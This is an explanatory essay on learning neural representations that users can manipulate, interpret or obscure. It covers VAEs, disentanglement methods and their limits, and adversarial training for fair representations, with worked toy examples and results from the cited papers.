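# Learning neural representations that users can control

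## What is a controllable representation, and why would a user want one?

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. A photograph enters as a list with a value for every pixel, and each layer turns the list it receives into another, until the last layer gives an answer such as "cat" or "dog". The list each layer produces is its *representation* of the photograph. In a *controllable* representation, a person knows where an attribute, such as eyeglasses, is encoded and can read, change or remove it there. Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so it doesn't control where attributes are encoded, and they are often spread over many numbers.

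### Encoders, decoders and codes

This is easiest to see in an autoencoder, which has two halves. The *encoder* takes a face x and returns a short list of numbers z, the *latent code*. The *decoder* takes z and returns x̂, a reconstruction of the face. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, writes the two as z = f(x) and x̂ = g(z), where z has fewer numbers than x. Training adjusts both halves until x̂ resembles x. Since the decoder receives only the code, the code must hold most of what matters about the face.

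A standard autoencoder puts no explicit constraint on its code, as *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) notes, so the code need not store information in any readable order. Suppose that one autoencoder happens to store glasses in z₁ and age in z₂. A second could store a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂ instead, with a decoder that first recovers z₁ = (a + b)/2 and z₂ = (a − b)/2 and then proceeds as the first one does. The two produce identical pictures and get the same training score, but no single number in the second code represents glasses. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and which one an autoencoder learns depends as much on its random starting weights as on anything a user might want. Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018) start from this problem in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, where they say it is "unclear" which dimension of a code goes with which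 aspect of the data.

Much of the work on control uses a refinement, the *variational autoencoder* or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder returns a small cloud of possible codes in place of a single one. For each dimension it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the code that goes to the decoder is z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. Training maximises

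$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's cloud for the face x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the face given the code. The term with the logarithm rewards good reconstruction. The term after the minus sign is a penalty for straying from the *prior* p(z), a distribution the designer chooses beforehand, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For these bell curves it equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) per dimension. A dimension that doesn't depend on the photograph (μ = 0, σ = 1) adds no penalty. Moving its mean to 2 adds 2 to the penalty, and narrowing its spread to 0.1 around a mean of 0 adds about 1.8, so recording a detail in the code is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction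 term by more than it increases the penalty.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the encoder could assign each photograph a narrow spot far from all the others, and the space between the spots would decode to nothing useful. The penalty helps with editing because it makes the clouds overlap near the centre, and neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar pictures, so a small change to a code gives a slightly different face. But it doesn't make each axis match a feature that a user could name. The usual prior is a round cloud, the same from every angle, so it doesn't tie glasses to one axis rather than to a blend of five.

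### Three aims and three users

Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, set out a research programme to address this gap in a series of talks. In *Controlling the Black Box*, a lecture at Columbia University in September 2019, Zemel (2019) argued that it is hard to understand how deep networks arrive at a response and how anyone can affect it. He proposed imposing some structure on the learned representation so that users could manipulate it, interpret it and in some cases obfuscate it.

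Someone retouching a portrait may want to manipulate the image by adding glasses or a smile while keeping the sitter recognisable. A bank employee reviewing a refused loan application needs interpretation, which means seeing which attributes the model found in the application and, if one is wrong, correcting that attribute to see whether the refusal stands.

The reason to obscure information is less obvious. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with online advertising. A *data owner* sells data about people to a *vendor*, who uses it to predict what each person will buy and sells the predictions. The owner wants the data to stay useful but does not want anyone to treat people differently by, say, sex. Some vendors may care only about accuracy, while others may intend to discriminate. The owner cannot supervise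 them but can decide what to give them, so it provides a representation with the sensitive attribute removed. A representation suits this purpose because it is reusable. Zemel's November 2019 slides, also titled *Controlling the Black Box*, note that one can remove the last layer of an image classifier and use the layer beneath it for many other image tasks.

The underlying theme of those slides is "information separation in representations". All three users need the information about an attribute to be in one known part of the representation and nowhere else, so that the retoucher can change that part, the bank employee can read it, and the data owner can delete it. By April 2020, in the talk *Learning Controllable Representations*, Zemel was dividing the code into components that a task depends on and components that it does not, and applying this division to classifiers that ignore changes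 they should notice.

### How to tell whether information is present

A data owner who claims that a code no longer contains an attribute needs a way to measure that. The standard quantity is *mutual information*,

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the attribute Y before anyone looks at the code Z, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If half of all faces wear glasses, H(Y) is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. A code that settles the matter leaves no uncertainty, and the mutual information is one bit. A code that always leaves odds of nine to one, one way or the other, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so carries 0.53 bits about glasses. Zero means that the code is no help at all, to anybody, however clever their method.

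The data owner wants that last property, but it also makes the quantity hard to compute, because an exact value requires a sum over every possible code. Klys and colleagues avoid this sum by using an *adversary*, a second network that learns to predict the attribute from the code while the encoder learns to produce codes that make the prediction fail. Madras and colleagues do the same and match the networks to roles in the advertising story. A classifier with an ordinary prediction task represents the vendor who only wants accuracy, and the adversary represents the one who wants to discriminate. Training alternates between updating the encoder and its supporting networks with the adversary fixed, and updating the adversary with the other networks fixed.

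In this arrangement, an encoder can beat a poor adversary without hiding much. Madras and colleagues warn that the owner will then underestimate the unfairness that a determined vendor could achieve. It is therefore safer to test the finished encoder with a network that played no part in its training. In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a *probe*, on its codes, using held-out data. A probe that succeeds shows that the codes contain the information, but a failure shows only that this kind of probe, with this much data, did not find it.

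### Three edits on a three-number face

Suppose a code h describes a person with three numbers, one each for glasses (0 for none, 4 for clearly visible), age (0 for a young adult, 3 for an elderly one) and smile. For now, the numbers are independent, and the decoder draws glasses whenever the glasses number is above 2. A fairly young, smiling person without glasses has the code (0, 1, 2). Nearly every intervention on a representation is a version of one of three edits.

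- *Set a dimension.* Replace the glasses number by 4. The code becomes (4, 1, 2), and glasses appear.
- *Add a multiple of a direction*, h + αv. With v = (1, 0, 0) and α = 4 the result is again (4, 1, 2). The difference shows on a face that starts at 1: setting gives 4, adding gives 5.
- *Project a direction out*, h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1 and h·v measures how far h extends along v. For (4, 1, 2) and the same v, h·v is 4, and the result is (0, 1, 2). Do this to every face and the glasses number is 0 for everyone, so nobody can tell who wore them.

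Now suppose that older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs, as they do in real ones. The average wearer has the code (4, 3, 2) and the average non-wearer has (0, 0, 2). Because the two attributes occur together so often in training, the decoder now draws glasses whenever the glasses number and the age number add up to more than 2.5.

Setting fails even for the average wearer. If the user sets the glasses number to 0, the code becomes (0, 3, 2) and the sum is 3, so the glasses stay in the picture.

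Adding a direction to a person's representation can add glasses, but it can also change other attributes. A user rarely knows the right direction in advance and has to find it from examples. The simplest way is to subtract the average representation of people without glasses from the average for people with glasses. The difference here is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5, so the unit direction is v = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Adding 5v to (0, 0, 2), a young person without glasses, gives (4, 3, 2), an elderly person with glasses.

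Projection fails in two ways, depending on the direction removed. If the data owner projects out the glasses axis, (4, 3, 2) becomes (0, 3, 2), and a vendor who guesses "glasses" whenever the age number is above 1.5 is still right about the average member of each group. If the owner projects out (0.8, 0.6, 0) instead, the two averages coincide at (0, 0, 2) and the vendor's rule stops working. But this projection also changes the code of an elderly person who never wore glasses from (0, 3, 2) to (−1.44, 1.92, 2), removing more than a third of the age number even though the glasses number was already correct.

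Each failure suggests a test that a claim of control ought to pass:

1. The edit changes the target. The place to check is the output, since in the example the glasses number moved and the picture did not.
2. The edit leaves everything else alone.
3. No copy of the information remains, as far as a fresh probe on the whole edited code can find.

The users do not need these three equally. The retoucher can accept a copy of "glasses" in the age number as long as the picture comes out right. The data owner's problem is the copy itself. The bank employee needs all three, because if a second copy affected the answer by another route, a correction would look effective in the code but the refusal would stand. Leaving the rest alone can also conflict with leaving no copy. When age is itself evidence of glasses, no edit can hide glasses completely and keep age intact.

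### Building the structure in, or editing afterwards

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) closely parallels the toy example. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator to turn random codes into images that an adversary can't distinguish from real ones. Shen and colleagues used already trained GANs that had not been built for editing. They generated 500,000 faces with one of them, scored each face for five attributes with a separate classifier, and fitted a flat boundary between the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring codes for each attribute. Each boundary serves as a probe, and the one for glasses was right on 95.6% of the clear cases held back from fitting and 80.1% of the entire set. The direction perpendicular to the boundary serves as v in h + αv.

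The directions overlapped much as in the example. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the glasses direction scored 0.38 with age and 0.52 with gender, and adding glasses changed both. To fix this for age, they subtract the part of the glasses direction that lies along the age direction. If n₁ and n₂ are the unit directions for glasses and age, the new direction is n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂. In the three-number face, this turns (0.8, 0.6, 0) into (0.8, 0, 0), and moving five units along the new direction adds glasses without changing age. This also worked in their sample images, but they report no success rate for the edits.

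The method has limits. Once a code lay more than about five units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. StyleGAN is a GAN that first converts its random code into a second, better separated one, and the repair did nothing in that second space. Moving along the age direction there also added glasses, even though the age and glasses directions were almost perpendicular, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Perpendicular directions are therefore poor evidence that an edit has no side effects.

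Shen and colleagues used a *post-hoc* method, which works on a model after training. The alternative is to impose the arrangement during training. Klys and colleagues compared the two approaches by adding and removing glasses. In a plain VAE, they added the difference between group averages, as in the toy example, and a separate classifier detected the change in 25.03% of cases (about 5% when adding glasses and 65% when removing them). Their own model gives each attribute a two-number subspace and uses an adversary to keep the attribute out of the rest of the code. With this model, the classifier detected the change in 99.59% of cases.

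Most of that gap came from having labels during training rather than from the subspace, since a simpler VAE whose decoder just receives the label "glasses" as an extra input already scored 96.04%. The subspace mainly added choice, such as different rims and sunglasses, where the simpler model offered little variety. Klys and colleagues also admit that the classifier is a lenient test. Its score keeps rising as the edit gets stronger, long after the picture has fallen apart, so an edit can score well on the target attribute despite severe side effects. For facial expressions they had a stricter check, a real photograph of the same person with the desired expression. The average squared difference from that photograph was 91.2 with no edit, 75.9 with the plain VAE and 71.1 with the subspace. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the jump from 25% to nearly 100%.

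Building structure into a representation during training requires someone to choose the attributes and collect labels for them before the model exists, and an attribute that nobody thought of gets no dedicated part of the representation. A post-hoc method can start from any finished model and a supply of scored examples, but it has to work with the representation as it is. Shen and colleagues trace the overlap between glasses, age and gender partly to their GAN's training photographs, in which older men were the most likely to wear glasses.

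## Can a network separate the attributes of its data without labels?

In the mid-2010s, researchers hoped that a network could find the attributes without anyone choosing or labelling them first. They assumed that a few *factors of variation*, such as a face's pose, age and glasses, account for most of the differences between pictures. They aimed for *disentanglement*, where each factor has its own dimensions of the code.

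### InfoGAN and β-VAE

The generator in an ordinary GAN receives a list of random numbers, and training doesn't favour any particular use of them. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split this input into noise z and a short code c, and changed the objective to

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I(c; G(z,c))$$

V(D,G) is the usual GAN objective, in which the generator G competes with the discriminator D. The new term is the mutual information between the code c and the generated picture G(z,c), weighted by λ. The generator increases it by producing pictures from which c can be inferred. Without this term, a generator that produced the same range of pictures for every c would do just as well.

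Since the exact mutual information is hard to compute, Chen and colleagues train another network, Q, to guess c from the picture x, and maximise

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|x)] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c; G(z,c))$$

A poor Q makes L_I too low, never too high, so a high L_I guarantees that the picture reveals the code.

Chen and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a three-part code, in which c₁ takes one of ten equally likely values and c₂ and c₃ are numbers between −1 and 1. In a run with just the ten-way code, L_I soon reached 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10 and the most information a ten-way choice can carry. In an ordinary GAN, the pictures contained little information about the code. With the full code, c₁ mostly determined the digit, while c₂ controlled its slant and c₃ its width. Matching each value of c₁ to a digit turned the code into a classifier with a 5% error rate, although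 training had used no labels. On photographs of celebrities, the codes controlled hairstyle, emotion and the presence of glasses.

A ten-valued code suits digits because there are ten digits, so some human knowledge had entered after all. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, raised this objection, along with the instability of GAN training. Their own method adds a single number, β, to the VAE objective:

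$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, where moving a dimension's mean from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the penalty. With β = 5 the same move adds 10, so the encoder keeps only details that greatly improve the reconstruction. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that, under this larger penalty, the most efficient code gives independent factors separate dimensions. They used β = 5 for pictures of chairs and β = 250 for celebrity faces, then moved one dimension at a time to see what changed. Separate dimensions controlled the chairs' rotation, width and leg style, although nobody had labelled width or leg style. Raising β also removes detail from the reconstructions. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) gives a proof that a higher β leads to worse reconstruction and more conditionally independent dimensions.

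Higgins and colleagues also proposed a measure of disentanglement. They pick a factor, say size, and generate pairs of pictures that share it and differ at random in everything else. They encode both pictures, take the absolute difference between the codes and average it over many pairs. If size has its own dimension, the average difference in that dimension is close to zero. A simple classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. Generating such pairs requires knowing the factors, so the measure only works on data that comes from a simulator or has labels.

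### Why single pictures can't settle the question

Independent dimensions need not correspond to the factors, as Higgins and colleagues point out themselves. Take a code with two independent numbers, z₁ for glasses and z₂ for age, each following a standard bell curve. The probability density is

$$p(z_1,z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

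$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The rotated numbers also follow standard bell curves and are independent. A decoder that undoes the rotation and then works like the original will produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. But the rotated code is useless for editing. A person of average age with clearly visible glasses has the code (2, 0), which becomes (1.41, 1.41) after rotation. If the user sets the first number to 0, the decoder undoes the rotation of (0, 1.41) and gets (1, 1). This only halves the glasses number, and it also makes the face older.

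Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any code z with two or more independent dimensions and a probability density, infinitely many reversible functions f leave the distribution of the code unchanged while making every new dimension depend on every old one (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). If g decodes z into pictures, then applying g to f⁻¹(ẑ) decodes the new code ẑ = f(z) into exactly the same distribution of pictures. A method that sees only the pictures cannot tell which of the two codes produced them, so its representation must be entangled with at least one.

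The argument doesn't require a bell curve. InfoGAN's c₂ and c₃ are uniform between −1 and 1, so rotating the pair directly would change its distribution. But one can stretch each number until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and squeeze each number back. The results are again uniform and independent. Every step is reversible, so the mutual information with the picture also stays the same, and InfoGAN's extra term doesn't favor the original code over the new one.

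Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement without labels requires *inductive biases*, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and that these have to suit the data. The standard VAE encoder has such a bias. For each picture, it produces a cloud of possible codes that can be wider along one axis than another but can't lie diagonally. If a picture shows clearly whether someone wears glasses but only roughly how old they are, the cloud is an ellipse stretched along the age axis. Rotating the code by 45 degrees would make that ellipse diagonal, which the encoder can't match, so the rotated code scores worse in training. But this preference depends on how precisely the encoder records each direction, and the directions it favors needn't match attributes that a person would name. If glasses and age need equal precision, the clouds are round and the preference disappears.

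### Twelve thousand models

The theorem leaves open whether such preferences are good enough in practice. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran each of six VAE-based methods, including β-VAE, on seven data sets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The data sets contained simple pictures of shapes, cars and similar objects. The researchers knew the factors behind each picture, so they could score every code on six published measures of disentanglement.

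On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a badly chosen penalty strength scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a well-chosen one.

A user without labels can't use any of the six measures to recognise a good run, because they all need the true factors. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear pattern of agreement with the scores. Borrowing settings from a labelled data set helped a little. When Locatello and colleagues took the setting that scored best on one data set and tried it on another, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time. When the measure changed as well, the figure fell to 54.9%. Even with the same data set and measure, and only a new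 seed, it was 80.7%.

These results weaken the earlier claims of success. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β using weakly labelled data or by looking at the pictures, but either way a person who knows the attributes makes the choice. A single disentanglement score is also less reliable than it seems. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures don't always agree on which codes count as disentangled.

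The training penalties also generally apply to the sampled code z = μ + σε, while people normally use the mean μ as the representation to edit. In most of the methods, a stronger penalty made the dimensions of the sampled code less dependent on one another but those of the mean code more dependent. Noise can hide such a dependence. For example, if two means are always equal and have a variance of 0.1, and each dimension adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9, the sampled numbers have a correlation of only 0.1, while the means have a correlation of 1.

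One of the main arguments for disentanglement was that it would let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 100 examples with those trained on 10,000, and found that codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably narrow the performance gap. They treat this as weak evidence because few of their models were well disentangled.

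### Pairs of pictures in place of labels

The impossibility theorem applies to a method trained on individual pictures. Suppose the method is trained on pairs instead, and one pair shows the same person with and without glasses. The original code represents these two pictures as (2, 0) and (0, 0), so only one number changes, while the rotated code represents them as (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 0), so both change. If every pair differs in just one factor, the rotated code doesn't fit the pairs, and training can rule it out.

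Information of this kind, which falls short of a full set of labels, is called *weak supervision*. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out when several forms of weak supervision guarantee disentanglement, including labels for only some factors, pairs that match in a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. Their guarantees for pairs still require someone to specify which factor each pair concerns. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, dropped that requirement. In their setting, two pictures differ in k factors, and the learner is given k but not which factors differ.

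They prove that any model that reproduces the distribution of the pairs and obeys the same rules must be disentangled. The proof assumes independent factors with continuous values, unlimited data, and a smooth, reversible relation between factors and pictures. It also requires the set of shared factors to vary from pair to pair, with some chance, for each factor, that two such sets have only that factor in common. The result doesn't determine the order of the factors or the scale of each, so the model might put age in dimension 7 with its direction reversed. A user would still have to look at edited pictures to find out.

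Their practical method, the Ada-GVAE, doesn't require knowing k either. It encodes both pictures and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two clouds for each dimension. It treats a dimension as shared if its divergence is below a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest. If the divergences are 3.0 for glasses, 0.2 for age and 0.4 for smile, the threshold is 1.6, so age and smile count as shared. The method replaces the two clouds in each shared dimension with their average, then decodes both pictures. A shared dimension can therefore hold only one value for the pair, and anything that differs between the pictures has to go into the other dimensions.

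In a comparison of over 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of real photographs of a robot arm, these methods consistently scored higher than the unsupervised ones. The researchers picked the best runs by how well they reconstructed the pairs, which requires no labels. The method worked better when fewer factors changed. An older method got worse when it was given partly wrong information, namely one changed factor when several had changed. There was also some evidence that reliably disentangled codes are useful, since codes that reconstructed the pairs well tended to lead to fairer predictions and to classifiers that performed better when the data shifted, for example from only red objects to objects of every other colour.

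The researchers could easily build the pairs in these experiments because they knew the underlying factors. For portraits, someone would have to find pictures that differ in only a few respects, perhaps neighbouring frames of a video. The assumption that the factors are independent is harder to meet. If older people wear glasses more often in the data, a code with independent dimensions cannot have one dimension that matches glasses exactly and another that matches age.

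### Giving each label a small subspace

With labels, the user knows which part of the code controls which attribute. The simplest way to use them is a *conditional VAE*, which gives the label y to the decoder along with the code z. To edit a photograph, the user encodes it, changes y from "no glasses" to "glasses" and decodes. But the decoder gets only one number to describe the glasses, so the user can only make the attribute stronger or weaker by scaling that number.

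The Conditional Subspace VAE, or CSVAE, of Klys and colleagues replaces the single number by a small subspace. The code has a general part z and, for each label i, a pair of numbers wᵢ. One encoder computes z from the photograph alone. Another computes w from the photograph and its labels, so w can record which glasses the sitter wears as well as whether there are any. (The Flexibly Fair VAE of Creager and colleagues uses a similar split to hide sensitive attributes.)

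The label determines the prior for w. For a face without glasses, the prior is centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a face with glasses, it is centred on (3, 3) with a standard deviation of 1. (The paper's formula swaps these two priors, but its editing procedure places the absence of glasses at the origin.) Faces without glasses therefore all get almost the same w, while w can vary more among faces with glasses.

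Training maximises a lower bound on the joint probability of photograph and label:

$$\log p(x,y) \ge \mathbb{E}[\log p(x|w,z)] - D_{KL}(q(w|x,y)\,\|\,p(w|y)) - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) + \log p(y)$$

The expectation is higher when w and z together give a good reconstruction. The first divergence keeps w close to the distribution for its label, and the second is the usual VAE penalty on z. The term log p(y) depends only on how common each label is.

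Klys and colleagues derive this bound by assuming that z is independent of the label, but maximising it doesn't make that true, and z could still record the glasses. They therefore minimise the mutual information I(Y;Z) as well. Since H(Y) is fixed, this means making the remaining uncertainty H(Y|Z) as large as possible. An adversary q(y|z) estimates the label from z, and the encoder minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y q(y|z)\log q(y|z)\Big]$$

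which is the adversary's uncertainty with a minus sign. When the adversary gives odds of nine to one, the sum is −0.47 bits. At even odds it is −1 bit, the lowest value possible with two outcomes. The encoder thus does best when z leaves the adversary guessing.

To switch an attribute, the user encodes the photograph into z, replaces its original w with a new point, and decodes the two together. The point (0, 0) removes glasses, and points around (3, 3) add them. In a model with subspaces for both glasses and facial hair, Klys and colleagues combined three styles of each on the same face.

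The second dimension of w makes the variety possible. A single number could only take a given face through one sequence of pictures, from no glasses to very obvious ones, whereas two numbers allow features such as rim thickness and lens darkness to vary separately. Training encourages the model to store these details in w, because the decoder needs them to redraw a sitter's own sunglasses and the adversary discourages storing them in z. On the Toronto Faces Dataset, a collection of greyscale portraits with labelled expressions, the subspace for happiness included smiles with and without visible teeth.

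The directions inside w have no names, however, so the user has to search a grid of points for the sunglasses. The impossibility theorem applies here on a small scale. The cloud around (3, 3) is round, so the prior does not align rim thickness with one axis and lens colour with the other.

### What the edits achieved

Klys and colleagues ran their classifier test on expressions and facial hair as well as glasses. The table shows how often the classifier detected the intended attribute after an edit.

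| Edit | Plain VAE | Conditional VAE | Conditional VAE with adversary | CSVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change expression (Toronto Faces) | 19.08% | 62.97% | 62.27% | 76.23% |
| Glasses, all edits | 25.03% | 96.04% | 95.16% | 99.59% |
| Add glasses | 5.04% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.38% |
| Remove glasses | 65.01% | 88.13% | 85.49% | 100.00% |
| Facial hair, all edits | 49.81% | 88.93% | 88.03% | 97.75% |
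| Add facial hair | 38.46% | 100.00% | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Remove facial hair | 61.17% | 77.86% | 76.10% | 95.50% |

The CSVAE beats the conditional VAE on glasses and facial hair only at removing them, because the conditional VAE already added both every time. An adversary alone didn't help with removal, so the subspace must contribute something the adversary doesn't. A plausible reason is that a decoder with a single number for "glasses" can't redraw a particular pair, so training pushes the details into z, where they remain when the user switches the label. In the CSVAE, those details can go into w, which the edit replaces.

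Expressions were harder. The CSVAE reached 98.70% for happiness but only 53.50% for fear and 47.09% for sadness. On fear and sadness, the conditional VAE reached 34.95% and 43.39%. Most of the labels came from a classifier that Klys and colleagues had trained on about 4,000 hand-labelled faces. They dropped every face that it classified with less than 90% confidence, which biases the test towards clear expressions.

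In the stricter comparison with real photographs, which covered only expressions, the CSVAE's average squared difference was just 4% lower than the conditional VAE's (71.1 against 74.3). For glasses, Klys and colleagues made no such comparison and did not check whether age or identity stayed the same. Their evidence for variety consists of sample pictures, as does their evidence that z is free of the attribute, because they did not train a new probe on z.

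The missing check on age matters because, when older people wear glasses more often, z can't exclude all information about glasses and still contain all the information about age. Some of the age information has to move into w or disappear. The user discards the original w during the edit, which may remove part of the information about the sitter's age. A stronger adversary would make this loss worse.

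### Labels in recent systems

Researchers still look for factors without labels, most visibly with sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of finished language models. Image generators now get much of their attribute control from text. Developers train them on captioned pictures, and a user can then ask in words for an attribute such as glasses. Captions are a kind of label, but training on them doesn't by itself make the model represent glasses in a separate part of its code.

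Some work on shaping VAE codes has moved to language. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Manchester, treats the roles in a sentence as its factors. In "animals require oxygen for survival", one factor is that animals do the requiring, and another is the verb "require". Zhang adds a reversible network that rearranges the codes of a frozen autoencoder, which encodes a sentence with one language model, BERT, and writes it out again with another, GPT-2. Without labels, the reversible network maps all sentences into one round cloud. With labels from an automatic grammar tool, it pulls each sentence towards the centre of a group, such as all sentences in which animals perform the action. This gives each attribute a region of the space, which is a looser aim than giving it an axis.

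The labels helped a little. Zhang tested how well a classifier could tell four leading roles apart from each code's nearest neighbours. It was right 97.9% of the time with the labelled rearrangement, 93.8% with the unlabelled one and 97.2% with Optimus, an existing sentence VAE built from the same two language models. For verbs, the figures were 92.2%, 86.9% and 91.1%. With other classifiers, the unlabelled version scored higher than Optimus, but the labelled version always scored highest.

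Zhang moved in a straight line between the codes for "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", and decoded points along the way. With Optimus, one of the decoded sentences was "humans eat plants for food", which dropped the verb "require". With the labelled version, every sentence kept it. But decoding could still lose an attribute. When Zhang ran codes back through the labelled network, only 86% of the sentences from the animal group still had animals in the leading role, against 89% for the unlabelled version. These results are limited to short scientific explanations with a regular structure, and the roles cover only the shallow part of a sentence's meaning.

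Another chapter of the thesis applies the approach to rules of reasoning, with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as the decoder. During training, Zhang varied the weight on predicting which rule an example follows. At a weight of 1.0, the rules were clearly separated inside the encoder. At 0.1, the model learned them poorly, and he suspects that it was memorising examples instead.

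## How can a network be trained to hide an attribute?

The data owner in the advertising example needs a representation from which no vendor can recover a person's sex. Deleting the "sex" column doesn't achieve this, because other columns, such as marital status or occupation, are evidence of a person's sex. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed learning a representation meant to lose the information about whether a person belongs to a protected group, keep as much other information about the person as possible, and keep what a later prediction needs.

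Slides from a 2023 retrospective at ICML, the machine-learning conference where the work first appeared, write these aims as one quantity to maximise:

$$I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X) - I(Z;S)$$

Here X is the person's data, Y the outcome to predict, S the group membership and Z the representation.

### Prototypes

The 2013 method describes each person by how close they are to K *prototypes*, which are invented people with the same kinds of attributes as real ones. If d(x, vₖ) is the distance between person x and prototype vₖ, the person maps to that prototype with probability

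$$P(Z=k|x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

Write Mₙₖ for this probability for person n. Each prototype also has a number wₖ between 0 and 1, such as the predicted chance of repaying a loan, and the prediction for person n is the weighted average ŷₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖwₖ. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts the wₖ to minimise

$$L = A_z \sum_k |M_k^+ - M_k^-| + A_x \sum_n (x_n - \hat x_n)^2 + A_y L_y$$

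In the first term, M⁺ₖ and M⁻ₖ are the average probabilities of prototype k inside and outside the protected group, so the term is zero when the two averages match for every prototype. The second term is the error from rebuilding each person's data as a weighted average of the prototypes, and L_y is the prediction error. The designer picks the three weights A.

Prototypes make hiding easy to compute, since the designer only has to compare K pairs of averages. If each pair matches, the average prediction is also the same for both groups. Suppose two prototypes have repayment chances of 0.9 and 0.2, and each group maps to the first with an average probability of 0.6 and to the second with 0.4. The average prediction for each group is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. This is a form of *demographic parity*, a fairness criterion that requires both groups to receive the favourable outcome at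 the same rate.

But two groups with the same average probabilities can still differ greatly. If every man has the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), half the women have (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1), the first term is zero. Yet anyone who sees the probabilities can tell the men from the women, and a lender who approves everyone with a prediction above 0.6 would approve half the women and none of the men. The parity guarantee holds only if the vendor receives a single prototype per person, drawn at random with these probabilities.

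Zemel and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data set, census records of 45,222 people, where the task was to predict an income above $50,000 and the protected attribute was sex. On test data, the average probability of any prototype differed by at most 0.0027 between the sexes. They also reused the representation to predict age, a task it was not built for. Compared with a predictor trained on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the difference in predictions between the sexes fell by more than 97%. They also trained a probe to predict group membership, and its accuracy moved well towards 50% on all three of their data sets, but the probe was linear, and they acknowledge that this result is specific to the method of prediction.

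### An adversary in place of averages

A short list of prototypes is a coarse description of a person. A code made of continuous numbers can hold more detail, but then there is no short list of averages to compare. Madras and colleagues train an adversary to look for any difference between the groups. Their encoder f produces the code Z, and three other networks use it: a classifier g that predicts the outcome Y, a decoder k that rebuilds the data X, and the adversary h, which predicts the sensitive attribute S. The objective is

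$$\min_{f,g,k}\;\max_h\;\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha L_C(g(Z),Y) + \beta L_{Dec}(k(Z,S),X) + \gamma L_{Adv}(h(Z),S)\big]$$

The first two terms are errors, and the third is the adversary's score, which increases as the adversary predicts S better. As before, the classifier stands for the indifferent vendor and the adversary for the malicious one. The decoder receives S separately, so the encoder doesn't have to store it for the reconstruction. After training, the owner keeps only the encoder.

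For demographic parity, the adversary's score is its accuracy on one group plus its accuracy on the other, minus 1. Guessing at random scores 0 and a perfect adversary scores 1. If 90% of the data are about men, an adversary that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time but still scores 0.

The best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the gap in acceptance rates that any vendor can produce from the code. Suppose a vendor accepts 70% of men and 50% of women. An adversary could copy the vendor's rule and answer "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone rejected. It would be right about 70% of the men and 50% of the women, for a score of 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap between the acceptance rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high.

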